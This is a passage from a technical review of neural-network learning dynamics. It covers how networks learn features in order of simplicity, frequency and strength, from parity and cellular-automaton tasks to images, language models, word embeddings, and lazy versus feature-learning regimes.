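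Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that reuse could lower the number of examples to $d^{\max(L/2,\,1)}$ at best. Dandi and colleagues disproved this for a large class of targets by showing that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough whatever the leap. Their proof fixes the output weights and assumes Gaussian inputs. They expect the effect to be common in practice because real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass through the data resembles reuse.

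The architecture also affects whether and when SGD escapes its starting point. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova et al., 2026) studies attention, whose weights form a $d\times d$ matrix. When the label has no first-order correlation with the hidden structure, online SGD directly on this matrix can stay stuck for $d^2\log d$ examples. If the matrix is written as $WW^T$ and SGD trains $W$, the network escapes within about that many examples under a mild condition. When the matrix is a product of two separate factors, the network escapes only if a fast change early in training breaks the symmetry of the starting point.

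High label noise may also create large gaps between what is learnable in principle and what efficient algorithms can learn, even when the task should be easy based on its generative exponent (*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, 2026).

### Features of equal complexity

When hidden features are equally complicated, their strengths can determine the order in which a network learns them. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a layered target in which each hidden feature is a random polynomial of degree $q$ in $d$ Gaussian inputs. The next layer sums the squares of the features, weighted by strengths $a_i$ that fall as a power of their rank, and the label is a function of this sum.

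They prove that feature $i$ becomes recoverable at about $d^{\,q}/a_i^2$ examples, so a feature half as strong needs four times as many. In a simulation with 400 inputs and 20 hidden features, the theory predicts that the weakest feature needs about 11 times as many examples as the strongest. The method recovered the features in order of strength, though the transitions were less sharp than in the theory. Each feature appears fairly suddenly, but the total error falls smoothly as the number of examples grows, because it combines many separate transitions.

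The order resembles that of the deep linear network, where the strongest modes also come first, but here the features appear in order as the number of examples grows, not as training proceeds. The method forms a matrix from the labels and products of the inputs, takes the matrix's main directions as the hidden features, and then fits the next layer, which differs from ordinary training. Based on earlier work on a related model, Wortsman Zurich and colleagues suggest that gradient descent would behave similarly.

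### Partial clues in cellular automata

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) tested the role of simple correlations in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task used a cellular automaton, a ring of 20 cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given the ring's starting state, the transformer had to produce the next eight states.

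For each rule, So and colleagues calculated how much an ideal predictor could learn about a cell's new state from at most a given number of the three cells that determine it. The table gives these amounts in bits, where 1 bit means a perfect prediction.

| Rule | New state of a cell | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | an asymmetric function of all three | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1 |
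| 90 | parity of the two neighbours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | parity of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The transformers learned Rule 110 easily. They learned Rule 90 at many dataset sizes but took longer as the dataset grew, and they rarely learned Rule 150 within the training budget. Two cells fully determine the output of Rule 90 but not of Rule 110, so partial information from single cells seems to have helped more than complete information from a pair. So and colleagues relate this to staircases, in which learning simple terms makes complicated ones easier to learn.

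So and colleagues then kept the rule but changed the starting rows. Under Rule 90, the state of one neighbour doesn't help predict a cell's next state if the starting row is uniformly random. If 14 of the 20 cells are 1, a cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 1 about 32% of the time, compared with 74% if that neighbour is 0. They trained transformers on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones and tested them on uniform rows. On the larger datasets, the transformers learned the rule in far fewer updates than when trained on uniform rows. In ±1 notation, the average of $x_1x_2\cdot x_1$ equals the average of $x_2$, so the parity $x_1x_2$ is linearly correlated with a single input only when the inputs are unbalanced.

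Random sampling creates weaker clues of the same kind. A small set of uniformly random rows happens to contain slightly more ones in some places than in others, and these imbalances fade as the set grows. This is partly why Rule 90 takes more updates on larger datasets, So and colleagues suggest. They compared two training sets of 2,000 rows with the same target outputs, and balanced one of them to remove the accidental one-cell clues at the first step. The transformers took longer on average to fit the balanced set. But balancing also changed other statistics of the inputs, and the comparison measured accuracy only on the training examples.

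Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, also found that extra data can slow transformers down on parities. After 10,000 training steps, transformers trained on more distinct examples sometimes had lower accuracy, whereas multi-layer perceptrons improved steadily with more data. The transformers were less affected by noisy labels but often failed to learn long parities that predicted the label perfectly. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons and used a different learning rate and regularization, so the architecture may not be the only cause of these differences.

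## Tests of the predicted order on images and text

In the parity and cellular-automaton tasks, the experimenters chose which patterns the data contained. Nobody has a list of the patterns in photographs or text, so tests on natural data need another way to rank patterns from simple to complex. Several studies rank them by how many inputs one has to look at together, and check whether networks learn the patterns with the fewest inputs first.

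### Means, then covariances, then the rest

The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic because it involves one pixel. The covariance of two pixels, which measures how they vary together, is second-order, and statistics that involve three or more pixels are higher-order. In a picture with three pixels, each +1 or −1, the class means differ if the pixels are brighter on average in one class. If the label is the product of two pixels, the means are equal, but the covariances separate the classes because the two pixels match in one class and differ in the other. If the label is the product of all three, only a third-order statistic separates the classes. The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn to use these statistics in increasing order.

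Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier can explain almost all of a deep network's improvement in the first passes through the data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied the complexity of the data distribution rather than that of the learned function. They trained networks on a series of synthetic datasets, each a closer approximation to the real one, and tested them on real data. For example, one synthetic dataset might share only its class means and covariances with the real images. If a network trained on it classifies real images as well as a network trained on the real images for the first thousand steps, then means and covariances are enough to explain the second network's improvement up to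 that point.

Early in training, the networks trained on synthetic data performed about as well as the network trained on real images. Networks used differences in class means first, then covariances, and higher-order statistics only later. Refinetti and colleagues showed this order in a solvable model of a single neuron and then in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It also held in networks pretrained on ImageNet. However, two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so the comparison does not show directly which statistics the network trained on real images used.

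Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks on real images and tested them throughout training on altered ones. Their reason for expecting an order comes from a Taylor expansion. For a single input $x$ with mean $\mu$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)]=L(\mu)+\frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]+\frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3]+\cdots$$

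The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on shrink quickly, so high-order statistics should hardly affect the loss at the start of training. The later terms can grow as training changes the derivatives, and Belrose and colleagues argue that these terms should become important roughly in order. They offer this argument as motivation, not as a proof.

One of their tests makes the smallest change that gives pictures of one class, such as airplanes, the means and covariances of another, such as trucks. If one pixel's brightness averages 0.6 in airplanes with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.4 in trucks with a standard deviation of 0.2, then a value of 0.7, one standard deviation above the airplane average, becomes 0.6, one standard deviation above the truck average. The edits can be subtle. After an edit that matched each pixel's range of values to those of goldfish pictures, a photograph of a Pekinese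 still showed a recognizable dog, with slightly redder fur.

A network that relied on the rest of the image would classify an edited airplane as a truck less often than the 10% expected from guessing. Every network that Belrose and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 went well above 10% at some point in training. When the edit transplanted both means and covariances, the rate for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, peaked at over 40% after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps. Edits that changed each pixel separately had their largest effect after about 512 steps.

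The other test uses random images that match only the low-order statistics of each class, either its means or its means and covariances, and are otherwise as random as possible. The random CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes to a person, but networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only the means than on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, a few models briefly did better on images whose pixels were drawn independently than on real ones.

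By the end of training, accuracy on the altered images had often fallen below chance, so the networks mostly no longer relied on the statistics they had used first. The exceptions were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to produce realistic pictures and learning other statistics therefore helped less. Network size made little difference, and Belrose and colleagues checked the result with a different optimizer and architecture. The late drop is harder to interpret than the early peak, because a trained network may give odd answers on any image so unlike its training data.

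The background in Waterbirds probably affects the class means, since pictures taken over water tend to be bluer. A distributional simplicity bias would then favour learning the background early.

### Single words, then pairs

For text, the equivalent of a mean is the frequency of each token, a word or piece of a word. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of one entry is how often the corresponding token occurs in that position, and the average of the product of two entries is how often two tokens occur together. Belrose and colleagues prove that every such average is the frequency of some n-gram, a combination of tokens, and that every n-gram frequency is such an average. A unigram is one token, a bigram two, and a trigram three.

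"Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity" tests the order on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. It uses two kinds of nonsense text generated from counts of the tokens and adjacent pairs in the Pile. The unigram text matches only the frequencies of single tokens, and the bigram text also matches the frequencies of pairs. The paper reports the models' loss on both texts at many points in training. No model can average a loss below 2.89 bits per byte on the unigram text or 2.04 on the bigram text.

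The loss on the unigram text reached its first low point before the loss on the bigram text did, and that low point was higher. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256. The losses then rose until about step 1,024, as they would if the models had started to use longer patterns that the nonsense text lacks. The curves barely changed across random seeds. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging researchers to study how training produces a model's behaviour, cites two further results from 2025. Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions correlate first with unigram, then bigram, then trigram probabilities. Chang and Bergen found a small subnetwork for bigrams that forms early.

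In the larger Pythia models, the losses on nonsense text fell again later, unlike those of the image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict what follows. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss on bigram text began to fall from earlier to later tokens in each sequence only after step 8,000, at about the time the overall loss on that text improved. This evidence is correlational. In smaller models, the loss eventually rose again, perhaps because they had less capacity to retain what they learned early. On text that matched the frequencies of three- or four-token sequences, the loss did not rise and fall this way, though it levelled off for trigrams.

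### Interactions among many words

Counting n-grams becomes impractical beyond a few tokens, because most long combinations never occur in the data. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided counting by training a network that can represent interactions only up to a chosen order. In an interaction of order three, for example, two tokens together affect a third in a way that neither does alone.

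Their network stacks simplified attention layers, whose attention weights do not depend on the input, and squares the activity between layers. With one layer, the prediction for a missing token adds up the effects of single tokens, which gives interactions of order 2, counting the missing token. Each additional layer doubles the number of other tokens that can be multiplied together, so $n$ layers capture interactions up to order $2^{n-1}+1$. Two layers give order 3, four give 9 and six give 33.

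Rende and colleagues trained such networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They used each network to rewrite 620 test stories, one token at a time, until the text reflected only the interactions that the network could represent. They call the rewritten collections clones. The two-layer network's clone contains lines such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words, on the real stories and tested it on each clone.

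| Test text | Highest order of interaction | Progress of the BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer clone | 3 | little improvement after 10,000 steps |
| Four-layer clone | 9 | little improvement after 30,000 steps |
| Six-layer clone | 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |
| Clone from another BERT | no set limit | still improving at 100,000 steps |

The losses on all the clones overlapped until about step 6,000, so until then the model gained nothing from high-order interactions. The order was similar when the model trained on Wikipedia text, and in a two-layer GPT-style model that predicts the next word. In that model, the loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps, although the loss on the clones fell smoothly, with no plateaus between stages. A smooth loss curve in a language model is thus weak evidence against learning in stages. Biderman and colleagues cite a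 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which the loss curves were smooth and separate breakthroughs became visible only when the loss was split by type of example.

The main weakness is that the rewriting procedure starts from real stories, and Rende and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original correlations may survive in the clones. They found that running the procedure for 70 rounds instead of 20 gave similar losses.

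### Word embeddings: an order computed from the corpus

These studies show that networks learn low-order statistics before high-order ones, but they don't identify which features of a text networks learn first. For a simple language model, theorists can compute this order from the text alone. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies word2vec, an algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers called an embedding. Training increases the dot product of two words' embeddings when the words occur near each other and decreases it for random pairs of words.

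Let $z_{ij}$ be the dot product for words $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ the probability that the pair occurs together and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$. Karkada and colleagues replace the loss by its Taylor approximation for small embeddings, which is quadratic in $z_{ij}$ and therefore quartic in the embeddings. Setting the derivative with respect to $z_{ij}$ to zero gives the value that the approximate loss favours for each pair, when both kinds of pair carry equal weight:

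$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The table $M$ has an entry for each pair of words. The entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, −2 if they never occur together, and nearly 2 if they occur together far more often than chance. If the algorithm's settings give every pair of words equal weight in the loss, training amounts to fitting $M$ with the dot products of the embeddings. From small, aligned starting weights, the strength of each eigenvector of $M$ then follows the same logistic curve as a mode of the two-layer linear network, with the eigenvalue in place of the singular value and time in suitable units. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are never learned, because a table of dot products between embeddings cannot have negative eigenvalues.

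Suppose an invented corpus has four equally common words, "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck". "Cat" occurs near itself twice as often as chance, near "dog" 4/3 times as often, and near "car" and "truck" a third as often, and the other words follow the same pattern. The entries of $M$ are then 0.67, 0.29 and −1. The eigenvector that separates animals from vehicles has eigenvalue 2.95, and the two that separate "cat" from "dog" and "car" from "truck" have eigenvalue 0.38. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the first reaches half its final strength at about $t=1.4$ and the others at about $t=7.8$. Embeddings with only one number per word would never distinguish "cat" from "dog".

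The exact solution of the simplified model predicts the course of training and the final embeddings from only the corpus statistics and the training settings. The embeddings acquire one independent direction at a time until they run out of dimensions. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that each of the top directions represents a recognizable topic. They report that the simplified model closely resembles word2vec in how training proceeds and how well the final embeddings perform on later tasks. Because the solution is exact only for the simplified model, applying its predictions to word2vec relies on this empirical match. Word2vec is also a shallow model, and the approximation is only guaranteed to be accurate while the embeddings are small.

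The solution also describes how more abstract relations emerge, such as those that let embeddings complete analogies by addition ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"). Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why this structure is already present in the top eigenvectors of a closely related table of the ratios $P_{ij}/P_iP_j$. The structure strengthens as more eigenvectors are included, then levels off. It remains even when every word pair involved in a given analogy is removed from the corpus, so it cannot depend on how often those pairs occur.

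The order depends on the loss as well as the corpus. In a simplified model of next-word prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that a suitably weighted squared loss makes the network learn all components at the same time.

### Frequency and complexity together

Some patterns are relevant to only a small part of the data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse a mixture of regression tasks that share one hidden layer. Task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the examples, and its target depends on several independent directions of the input with strengths $\lambda_{k,1}\ge\lambda_{k,2}\ge\dots$ A simple task has a few strong directions, and a complex one has many directions of similar strength. The utility of a direction is

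$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the best network with $N$ hidden units keeps the $N$ directions with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 80% of the examples and has ten directions of strength 0.1 each, while a rare task makes up 20% and has a single direction of strength 1. Each common direction then has a utility of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the rare one has a utility of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The best network with one hidden unit therefore learns all of the rare task and none of the common one.

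The theorem gives the order in which directions are added as the network gets wider, which may differ from the order in which a single network learns them during training. Huang and colleagues expect training to follow the same order, moving from saddle to saddle. In simulations with 32 tasks, the final loss on each task closely matched the theorem's prediction for many network widths and distributions of task frequency.

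They then also varied complexity, so that a task needed between 2 and 12 directions to cover 90% of its total strength. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order. The network learned the third direction of the rarest and most complex task before some of the weaker directions of more common, simpler tasks. For example, if the $j$th direction has strength $1/j$ in the complex task and $1/j^3$ in a simple one, the third directions have strengths 0.33 and 0.04, so the network learns the complex task's third direction first unless the simple task is over nine times as common.

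Huang and colleagues conclude that a network may learn a common task after a rarer one if the common task is more complex. Their simulations do not show this happening between whole tasks, because the most common task was always the simplest.

A second set of experiments used OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues mixed in an artificial task at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per training step to one every ten steps. They gave 100 random tokens a hidden order, and the model had to report which of two tokens came first in that order. The models learned the task sooner when it was more frequent, and larger models could learn it at lower frequencies. The models also got new pairs right, so they had learned the order and not just memorized the examples.

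The models also ended with a higher loss on the task when the same number of examples came in rarer, larger batches. The theory explains this with a single hidden unit that two tasks compete for. After an update on the rare task, each update on the common task multiplies the unit's alignment with the rare task by $1-2\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, ten updates on the common task leave the unit with 82% of the alignment it gained, and a hundred leave it with 13%. Larger models have spare units, so the common tasks overwrite less of what the model learned from the rare task.

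### Simplicity or frequency

Biderman and colleagues raise an objection that applies to most of the evidence from natural data. Networks may simply prefer patterns that occur disproportionately often, while nature, or the way people collect data, supplies mostly patterns that low-order statistics and slow waves describe well. The distributional simplicity bias and spectral bias would then both be by-products of how often patterns occur. They present this as a possibility and do not test it. They also ask whether any existing theory could have predicted the behavior of OpenFold, a protein-structure model that appeared to learn the spatial dimensions of its structures one after another.

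The n-gram tests cannot resolve the objection. A three-word phrase contains its first two words, so a short pattern is always at least as common as any longer pattern that contains it. The image experiments have the same problem, since natural images determine both how simple a statistic is and how much it helps.

The OLMo experiments varied only how often a task appeared, so they show that frequency has an effect of its own. Isolating the effect of simplicity requires patterns that are equally common but differ in complexity. The simulation by Abbe and colleagues with four products of inputs comes close. All four products contributed to the label in every example, and the network still learned them in order of how many new inputs each one added. In the sine-wave experiments by Rahaman and colleagues, every wave was present across the whole input range, and the network still learned the slow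 ones first. Both tasks are artificial, but they show that simplicity can affect the learning order even when simpler patterns are not more common.

Rende and colleagues also trained a network with three of their simplified attention layers on artificial text in which tokens interact only in groups of four. Its loss levelled off first at that of the best model with pairwise interactions, then at that of the best model with three-way interactions, before it learned the four-way ones. The last layer changed first and the earliest layer last, because a shortcut connection lets the last layer use the input tokens directly, while the earlier layers get no gradient until the weights of the later ones have grown. Since the data contained only four-way interactions, the stages reflect the architecture and the way it trains.

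An advocate of the frequency account could still reply that pairs of tokens recur more often than groups of four. The artificial text had ten kinds of token and 25,600 training sequences. If all combinations were equally likely, a given pair would appear in two given positions about 256 times, and a given group of four would appear in four given positions two or three times. If frequency means how often a specific combination recurs, no experiment can separate the two accounts, because a pattern over fewer inputs always recurs more often. An experiment can separate them only if frequency means the share of examples to which a pattern applies.

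The word-embedding result doesn't fully support either account. With equal weights, the table $M$ compares how often each pair of words occurs together with how often it would by chance, so two rare words can have as large an entry as two common ones. An eigenvalue is large when many words share the same pattern of association, as words on the same topic do.

None of these studies varies frequency and complexity independently on natural text. The OLMo design would allow this, because Huang and colleagues used a second artificial task, addition modulo 100, in the same format as the comparison task. Only the larger models learned addition well enough to answer new questions, and only when it was frequent. Training one model on text with frequent addition and rare comparison would show whether it still learns comparison, the simpler task, first.

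## When feature learning changes the predicted order

The eigenvalues of the initial kernel determine the order of learning only while the weights barely change. One-layer and two-layer linear networks can learn the same modes in opposite orders. The order can also reverse within a single two-layer network, depending on whether it trains in the lazy or the rich regime.

### Two directions, two orders

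Suppose the inputs vary independently along direction A, with variance 4, and direction B, with variance 1. The network should output two numbers, 0.25 times the input's component along A and 3 times its component along B. The strength $s$ of each mode is its variance $d$ times its coefficient, which gives 1 for A and 3 for B.

In the lazy regime, the network behaves like one with a single layer, so $\tau\,du/dt=s-d\,u$. If $u$ starts at zero, then $u(t)=\frac{s}{d}(1-e^{-dt/\tau})$, which reaches half its final value at $\tau\ln 2/d$ regardless of the target coefficient. A is half learned at $0.17\tau$ and B at $0.69\tau$.

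In a two-layer network with small, balanced weights, $\tau\,du/dt=2u\,(s-d\,u)$. Writing $v=d\,u$ turns this into the logistic equation $\tau\,dv/dt=2v\,(s-v)$ with starting value $d\,u_0$, so the halfway time is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{d\,u_0}-1\right)$$

With $u_0=0.001$, B is half learned at $\frac{\tau}{6}\ln 2999\approx1.33\tau$ and A at $\frac{\tau}{2}\ln 249\approx2.76\tau$. When B is half learned, A has reached about 5% of its final value.

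Apart from the logarithm, the lazy network learns directions in order of variance, and the two-layer network learns them in order of variance times coefficient. These orders differ when the direction with less variance has a coefficient large enough to make its product larger. Here A has 4 times the variance of B, but B's coefficient is 12 times as large. B also accounts for 97% of the initial loss, so the lazy network first learns the direction that contributes less to its error.

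The reversal requires the network to learn the two directions separately. It can do this if it has two outputs, or if it is a diagonal network, in which each input has its own weights. If a fully connected network has a single output for the sum of both contributions, the data contain only one mode, the blend (1, 3). Small weights grow along this blend, and the weight on A reaches half its target when the weight on B is at only about 15% of its target. A shortcut and an intended feature usually predict the same label, so they resemble the single-output case more than the two-output one.

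### What moves a network between the regimes

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach described the role of output scale in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019). For example, suppose a two-layer network has one weight per layer, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 1. Its output is $\alpha(ab-1)$, which starts at zero, and the target is 3. With $\alpha=100$, the product $ab$ only has to rise to 1.03, which changes each weight by 1.5% and the kernel by 3%. With $\alpha=1$, the weights double and the kernel quadruples. With $\alpha=0.1$, the kernel grows 31-fold. With a larger multiplier, the weights need to move less, so training stays closer to the lazy equations.

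Larger starting weights have a similar effect, because a small relative change is then enough to fit the data. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks in which a single number sets the starting size. As that number grows without limit, training enters the kernel regime. At 1, the network learns features, and far below 1 it is conjectured to move from saddle to saddle.

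The balance between layers matters too. For inputs of unequal variance, the equation for a mode in unbalanced layers, with $c$ again the difference between the layers' squared weights, becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\;(s-d\,u)$$

The table gives the halfway times for A and B when both directions start with the same weights.

| First-layer weight | Second-layer weight | A half learned | B half learned |
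|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | $2.76\tau$ | $1.33\tau$ |
| 0.32 | 0 | $1.07\tau$ | $0.80\tau$ |
| 0.47 | 0 | $0.66\tau$ | $0.66\tau$ |
| 1 | 0 | $0.17\tau$ | $0.39\tau$ |
| 10 | 0 | $0.002\tau$ | $0.007\tau$ |

The order flips at a starting weight of about 0.47, well before the network becomes fully lazy. In the fourth row, the kernel still changes noticeably while the network learns B, but the network already follows the lazy order. Predicting the order for a network between the two regimes therefore requires knowing where it lies between them.

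In nonlinear networks, imbalance need not mean laziness. *Get rich quick* gives exact solutions in which unbalanced starting weights promote rapid feature learning.

### Silent alignment

In a network with small weights, the features can change before the loss shows any sign of it. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network with one output $a\cdot Wx$, whose kernel at any moment is

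$$K(x,x')=x^{T}W^{T}W\,x'+|a|^2\,x\cdot x'$$

The second term treats every input direction alike. The first can favor some directions, depending on what $W$ has learned.

Let the inputs be whitened and let the target be $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a unit vector. Early in training, the first layer grows almost entirely along $\beta$. After a time of about $\tau/s$, the kernel is proportional to $x^{T}(\beta\beta^{T}+I)\,x'$, so it is twice as large along the task direction as along any other. From then on, only its overall size changes. The loss starts to fall much later, after a delay that grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the mode's starting strength. If $s=1$ and the mode starts at 0.001, the kernel reaches this form within about $\tau$, and the network is half trained at $3.45\tau$.

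With $L$ layers, the final kernel is $L$ times as large along the task direction as along the others. For three or more layers, the time to align the kernel with the task and the time to reduce the loss both grow as the same power of one over the size of the starting weights, so theory alone does not determine which happens first. In simulations, alignment came first.

When the kernel stops changing direction before the loss falls, the trained network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with its final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a two-layer ReLU network and 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel aligned with the labels by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about 300. Regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's predictions on new digits, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A convolutional network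 trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images with the Adam optimizer behaved similarly.

Whitening matters because, when the inputs have unequal variances, the first layer starts along the input-output correlations and has to turn towards the target coefficients while the loss is falling. In the single-output version of the two-direction example, the first layer would start along (1, 3) and finish along (0.25, 3). Atanasov and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images whitened to varying degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the kernel kept turning and the worse the final kernel matched the network, though it still matched much better than the starting kernel did.

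With several outputs, even whitened data can spoil the separation. The weakest mode has to finish aligning before the strongest starts to reduce the loss, which requires

$$\frac{1}{s_{\min}}\ll\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\ln\frac{s_{\max}}{u_0}$$

With strengths 3 and 1 and $u_0=0.001$, the two sides are 1 and 2.7. With strengths 10 and 1 and the same $u_0$, they are 1 and 0.9, so the network is already learning the strong mode while the features for the weak mode are still forming.

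### Kernel order in networks that learn features

The starting kernel might predict which functions a network learns quickly even if it predicts the trained network's answers badly. Karkada and colleagues tested this with their formula for kernel eigenvalues, which needs only the variances of the data and the form of the kernel. They used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that the networks learn features. The inputs were either 200-dimensional Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, with a fresh batch at every step. They trained each network on one polynomial of the inputs and recorded how long the error took to fall to 0.1.

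In the feature-learning regime, polynomials with larger predicted kernel eigenvalues $\lambda$ still took less time to learn, on both the images and the Gaussian data, but the gaps between their learning times were smaller than in the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues moved the networks between regimes by rescaling the output.

| Regime | Training time grows as | Extra time for an eigenvalue 100 times smaller |
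|---|---|---|
| Lazy | $\lambda^{-1}$ | 100 times |
| Feature learning | $\lambda^{-1/2}$ | 10 times |
| Very strong feature learning | about $\lambda^{-0.4}$ | about 6 times |

The exponent of one half stayed the same when the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and data variances changed. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the 0.4 depends on such settings. To check that the networks were learning features, they examined the first-layer weights after training on simple targets and found them concentrated on the inputs that the target depended on.

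A linear network suggests why the predicted order held here but not in the two-direction example. Karkada and colleagues scaled all their polynomials to the same size. If a linear target along a direction of variance $d$ has variance 1, its coefficient must be $1/\sqrt d$, so its strength is $s=d/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. Learning time in a two-layer network is roughly proportional to $1/s$, which gives $d^{-1/2}$, the same exponent as in the experiment. When targets are the same size, those along higher-variance directions are always stronger, so the lazy and rich orders agree. In the two-direction example, however, the part of the target along B has 36 times the variance of the part along A.

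The experiment also trained a separate network on each polynomial, so it measures how hard each one is to learn alone, not which one a network learns first when a single target contains several. The difference can matter a lot for a staircase target, where learning the simple terms speeds up learning the complicated ones. This never happens with a fixed kernel.

Training noise may also keep networks favoring smooth functions while their kernels change. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and in the function-space theory by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, random noise makes the network drift towards functions that many settings can produce. The theory shows that this drift tends to give the fastest learning rates to the directions that least reduce the number of such settings. For ReLU networks, these are the smooth directions, because moving the function along them changes little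 about where the units switch on and off. The effect grows with the noise and vanishes under gradient flow, so none of the solvable models described so far contain it. The theory assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of the noise from ordinary sampling of training examples.

### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin and colleagues propose a rule for the order in which a two-layer network with small starting weights learns features, including networks with nonlinear units. They divide the hidden neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones, which contribute to the output. In their model, training alternates between two steps.

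In the first step, the active neurons stand still. Their output leaves a remaining error $r(x)$, the target minus the network's output, and each dormant neuron changes its weights to increase its utility

$$U_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x;\theta)\cdot r(x)\big]$$

Here $f_i(x;\theta)$ is the neuron's output when its weights $\theta$ are scaled to length 1. The utility measures how well this output matches the remaining error. Because the dormant neurons barely affect the network's output, the weights of each one turn and grow independently of the others. The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. In the second step, the active neurons train together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and so the utilities of the neurons still dormant, and the two steps repeat.

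The waiting time follows from the growth equation for a neuron's size. Let $\kappa$ be the number of small weights that multiply together in its output, which is 2 for a linear or ReLU neuron and 3 for one that squares its activity. A neuron that starts at size $\rho$ becomes active when

$$\int 2U\,dt=\ln\frac1\rho\quad(\kappa=2),\qquad \int 3U\,dt=\frac1\rho-1\quad(\kappa=3)$$

Random differences at the start therefore matter much more when $\kappa=3$, as Zhang and colleagues also found for quadratic networks.

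For a diagonal linear network, each neuron's highest utility is half the strength of its correlation with the remaining error. This is 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A in the two-direction example, so the rule correctly predicts that B is learned first. Starting from $u_0=0.001$, it predicts that B becomes active at $1.04\tau$ and A at $3.1\tau$, compared with exact halfway times of $1.33\tau$ and $2.76\tau$. The rule also handles correlated inputs. In the diagonal network for Waterbirds, it predicts that the background becomes active at about $1.2\tau$ and the bird at about $11\tau$, compared with halfway times of $1.1\tau$ and $14\tau$ from the full equations.

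Kunin and colleagues prove that the rule matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks as the starting weights shrink to zero. For other networks, the evidence comes from simulations. In fully connected linear networks, where all the neurons grow together, they apply the rule to directions instead of neurons. The resulting conjectured sequence of modes closely matched training, including when the inputs' axes did not line up with the task.

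They also applied it to a simplified attention network that has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Each attention head learns one principal direction of the inputs. A direction's utility is proportional to the square of its variance, so a direction with half the variance has a quarter of the utility.

Kunin and colleagues' new nonlinear result concerns modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, as on a clock. The network receives each number as a fixed pattern of $p$ values, rotated by that number of places, and must output the pattern rotated by the sum. Its hidden neurons square their activity. Any such pattern is a sum of waves, and they prove that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when it is tuned to the largest remaining wave. This utility is proportional to the cube of the wave's size, so a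 wave half as large gives an eighth of the utility.

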